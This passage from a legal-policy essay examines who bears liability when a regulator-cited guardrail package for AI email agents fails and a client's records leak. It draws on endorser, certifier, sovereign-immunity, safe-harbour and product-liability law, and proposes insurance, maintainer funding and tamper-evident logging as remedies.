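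The endorser's knowledge and control explain much of the difference. The blood bank association and the pool institute each knew about a specific danger and could have acted on it, and the association also inspected those who followed its advice. The NFPA published general guidance and left its use to others. But in 1999 a California appeals court refused to hold the same blood bank association liable for the same advice, mainly because the science had been uncertain and the court feared that liability would harm medical debate. A New Jersey court also ruled for the pool institute in 1987, because the institute couldn't force anyone to follow its standards.

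Which line of cases better fits a guardrail package would probably depend on what is in the public bug tracker. Suppose a foundation has endorsed the email rule as safe for client records. If somebody reports the gap at example.org and the foundation keeps recommending the rule unchanged for six months, its position is much like the pool institute's. A foundation that has only published a format such as ACS, and never vouched for anybody's list of domains, is more like the NFPA. The comparison is limited because *Snyder* and *Meneely* involved grave physical injuries, and a court may hesitate to extend them to stolen money.

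Endorsing a product can sometimes be enough to make the endorser liable. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. The magazine had told readers that it made sure the products it approved were good. A trade association that put its badge on a package without testing it would take a similar risk.

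### The auditor and the authority

The leading European case on certifiers concerned breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse secretly filled implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had assessed the manufacturer's quality system, as EU law required, and visited its premises eight times over ten years, always by appointment. Elisabeth Schmitt had her implants removed in 2012 and sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that visiting unannounced or checking the purchase records would have exposed the fraud.

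In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice held that such a certifier has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But the certifier must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply. The court recognised that the certifier's role exists to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to decide whether patients can claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In cases brought by other patients, French appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021.

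An auditor of AI agents could rely on *Schmitt* if it had no reason to suspect the rule itself and had confirmed that the accountant ran the cited version. Its position would be much weaker if the logs it reviewed showed client records going to example.org. The case also applies more directly to an auditor required by EU law than to one a firm hires voluntarily. The external auditors under the White House accord are closer to the second kind, and their contracts with the AI companies will probably define most of their duties.

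The authority is the hardest defendant to hold liable. People can sue the US government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve a policy judgment, and choosing which package to cite is almost certainly such a decision. The Supreme Court limited this protection in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. It allowed the claim to proceed if officials had approved the vaccine without test data that the rules required them to obtain. A law that required the authority to test each version before citing it would protect clients through the testing itself and, under *Berkovitz*, give them a claim if the authority skipped the test.

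Depositors who had lost their savings in a German bank sued the state for supervising the bank poorly. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Paul* (2004) that the banking directives gave them no right to compensation for poor supervision. A client would face a similar argument unless the law on agents clearly gave individuals a right to proper supervision.

### How a safe harbour can leave a victim with nobody to sue

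Several US states reward firms for following a named framework, but the rewards differ widely. Under Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the "most recent version" of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The reference to NIST's profile is dynamic, meaning that it covers later versions. Following a framework is not enough unless the defendant also discovers the violation.

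The Texas defence also does little to limit victims' claims. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, which mainly forbids certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as intentional discrimination. A client whose records leaked couldn't have sued under it anyway, and can still bring any other claim they have. A guardrail package wouldn't qualify as a framework for managing risk, though running one might help a firm show that it followed such a framework.

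Ohio's data protection law of 2018 is closer to the accountant's case. It gives a firm a full defence to tort claims that poor security caused a data breach, if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The list includes the controls published by the Center for Internet Security, and firms have a year to adopt a revised edition.

Suppose Ohio added the email rule to that list and treated running it as enough, and suppose the leaked file also contained the bank details of the client's employee. The employee loses $20,000 and sues:

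- The accountant has the statutory defence. The client might still sue for breach of contract, but the employee never had a contract with the accountant.
- The builder sold the agent to the accountant, and the bar on negligence claims for financial loss may protect it from strangers.
- Microsoft can make the same argument, and it never charged for the code.
- The trade association cites *Grinnell*, and the auditor points out that it worked for the accountant.
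- The authority made a policy judgment when it cited the rule.

Each of these answers is defensible on its own, but together they leave the employee with the whole loss, even though the authority chose the rule, Microsoft wrote it and the accountant profited from the agent.

Making the package compulsory in the EU could have a similar effect on claims for physical harm. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". If the law required builders to use the email rule's exact list, which blocks only one domain, a builder could use this defence against the client whose former partner found their address. If following the rule only gave a presumption of conformity, the defence would probably fail, because the builder was free to block more domains. The directive lets member states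 set up compensation schemes for victims who find no liable party, but doesn't require them to.

Legislatures can reward good practice without denying victims compensation. Connecticut protects firms that follow a recognised security framework from punitive damages after a breach, but the firms still have to compensate the victim. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with lighter requirements for the smallest. Under either approach, an accountant who ran the email rule might avoid punitive damages, but the employee could still seek the $20,000.

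### Would liability drive maintainers away?

Open-source developers reply that somebody who gives code away can't insure against every use of it. This argument has already changed EU law. When the Commission first proposed the Cyber Resilience Act, the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned that it could become financially responsible for products that contained its code, although it earned nothing from them. The final Act includes a steward category with lighter obligations, and a registry doesn't become a distributor merely by hosting packages. Some companies want more protection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists among its unresolved concerns that incidental supporters could count as stewards.

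Most of the evidence on volunteers consists of predictions like the foundation's. The evidence on companies is better. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough helped drive two of its three American manufacturers out of the market. Volunteers have less to gain from staying, so at least some of them would probably stop publishing.

But this argument applies much less to Microsoft than to a volunteer, because Microsoft has lawyers, insurance and a commercial interest in the toolkit's success. A sensible rule would distinguish maintainers who only publish code from those who invite a regulator to cite it or use the citation to sell services. A volunteer who only publishes code should take on no new liability when a regulator cites it without asking.

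### Keeping somebody answerable

The simplest remedy is to keep the duty to the victim on the firm that uses the agent, whatever package it runs. The client and the employee would then know whom to sue, and the firm could recover its losses from the builder by contract. The firm also chose to give the agent access to the mailbox. AAIF says that an agent's autonomy doesn't move responsibility from the company to the agent. A two-person accountancy may object that it can't evaluate a guard model or bargain with a large vendor. Damages owed to a hundred clients could also bankrupt it, so the duty needs to be backed by enough money to pay claims.

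Compulsory insurance could compensate people harmed when a package fails. Suppose 10,000 firms use email agents, one in 100 has a harmful leak each year, and the average claim is €20,000. Claims would total €2 million a year, or €200 per firm before the insurer's costs. A shared package makes this estimate less reliable because firms that run the same rule can fail together. If attackers exploited a gap in that rule at half the firms in one week, claims would total €100 million, equal to 50 years of premiums. After the CrowdStrike outage, the insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had lost $5.4 billion and that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

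An authority that makes a package compulsory creates much of this shared risk, so there is a good argument that the state should cover losses too large for insurers. The United States created a similar scheme for vaccines in 1986. A small tax on each dose pays for a compensation fund, and injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. This kept vaccines available and gave injured people a source of compensation. Vaccine injuries are usually spread over time, but a failure in a shared package could cause many losses at once, so a fund for guardrail failures would need larger reserves.

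Funding maintainers addresses the problem earlier. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Afterwards, large technology companies pledged several million dollars to it and other neglected projects. A regulator shouldn't wait for a disaster before paying to maintain a package it has cited. One possible channel is the Cyber Resilience Act, which lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to attest the security of open-source software. Companies that use the software or public administrations could finance the checks. Funding also makes it fair to ask a steward for commitments, such as answering reports within a set time, that an unpaid volunteer can't reasonably make.

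All these remedies depend on finding out what went wrong. Nugteren cites 2025 research in which the best AI method identified which agent in a group had caused a failure only 53.5% of the time, and which step had caused it 14.2% of the time. Human experts spent more than 30 hours labelling the failures and remained unsure about many of them. Current models would probably do better, but if nobody recorded the version number, investigators cannot recover it.

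A useful log would record the digital fingerprint of the package, its dependencies and settings, the identifier of any guard model, the proposed action, the verdict, and what the host then did. It should also cover the agent's earlier steps, which, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out, can turn an ordinary email into a leak. For the leaked tax return, the record would point to different people:

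| What the log shows | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The email never reached the check | Whoever connected the package to the agent |
| The check returned "deny" and the email still went out | The builder of the host |
| The cited version ran and returned "allow" | The rule, and whoever wrote, endorsed or cited it |
| An old version ran weeks after a fix came out | Whoever controlled updates, usually the firm or the builder |
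| The fingerprint matches no genuine release | The attacker, and anyone who skipped a required check on the release |

These entries help divide the loss among the companies, but they shouldn't determine whether the victim gets paid. Under the Product Liability Directive, releasing a better version doesn't by itself show that the earlier one was defective. This is sensible, because maintainers would otherwise have a reason to delay fixes.

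The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping the logs of high-risk systems is too short for this purpose. A victim has three years to bring a product claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, normally up to an outer limit of ten years. The employee might discover the fraud only after the accountant had lawfully deleted the record. If a defendant withholds relevant evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective, but it is unclear whether this presumption would help against a firm that no longer has the evidence.

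Firms could keep the fingerprints, settings and verdicts for the full period and delete the contents of the emails much sooner, which would also protect clients' privacy. They should lodge a fingerprint of each day's log with an outsider, so that nobody can rewrite the record without detection after a complaint. A firm that claims a safe harbour but can't produce the log for the relevant day should lose the protection, because only that firm could have kept the proof.
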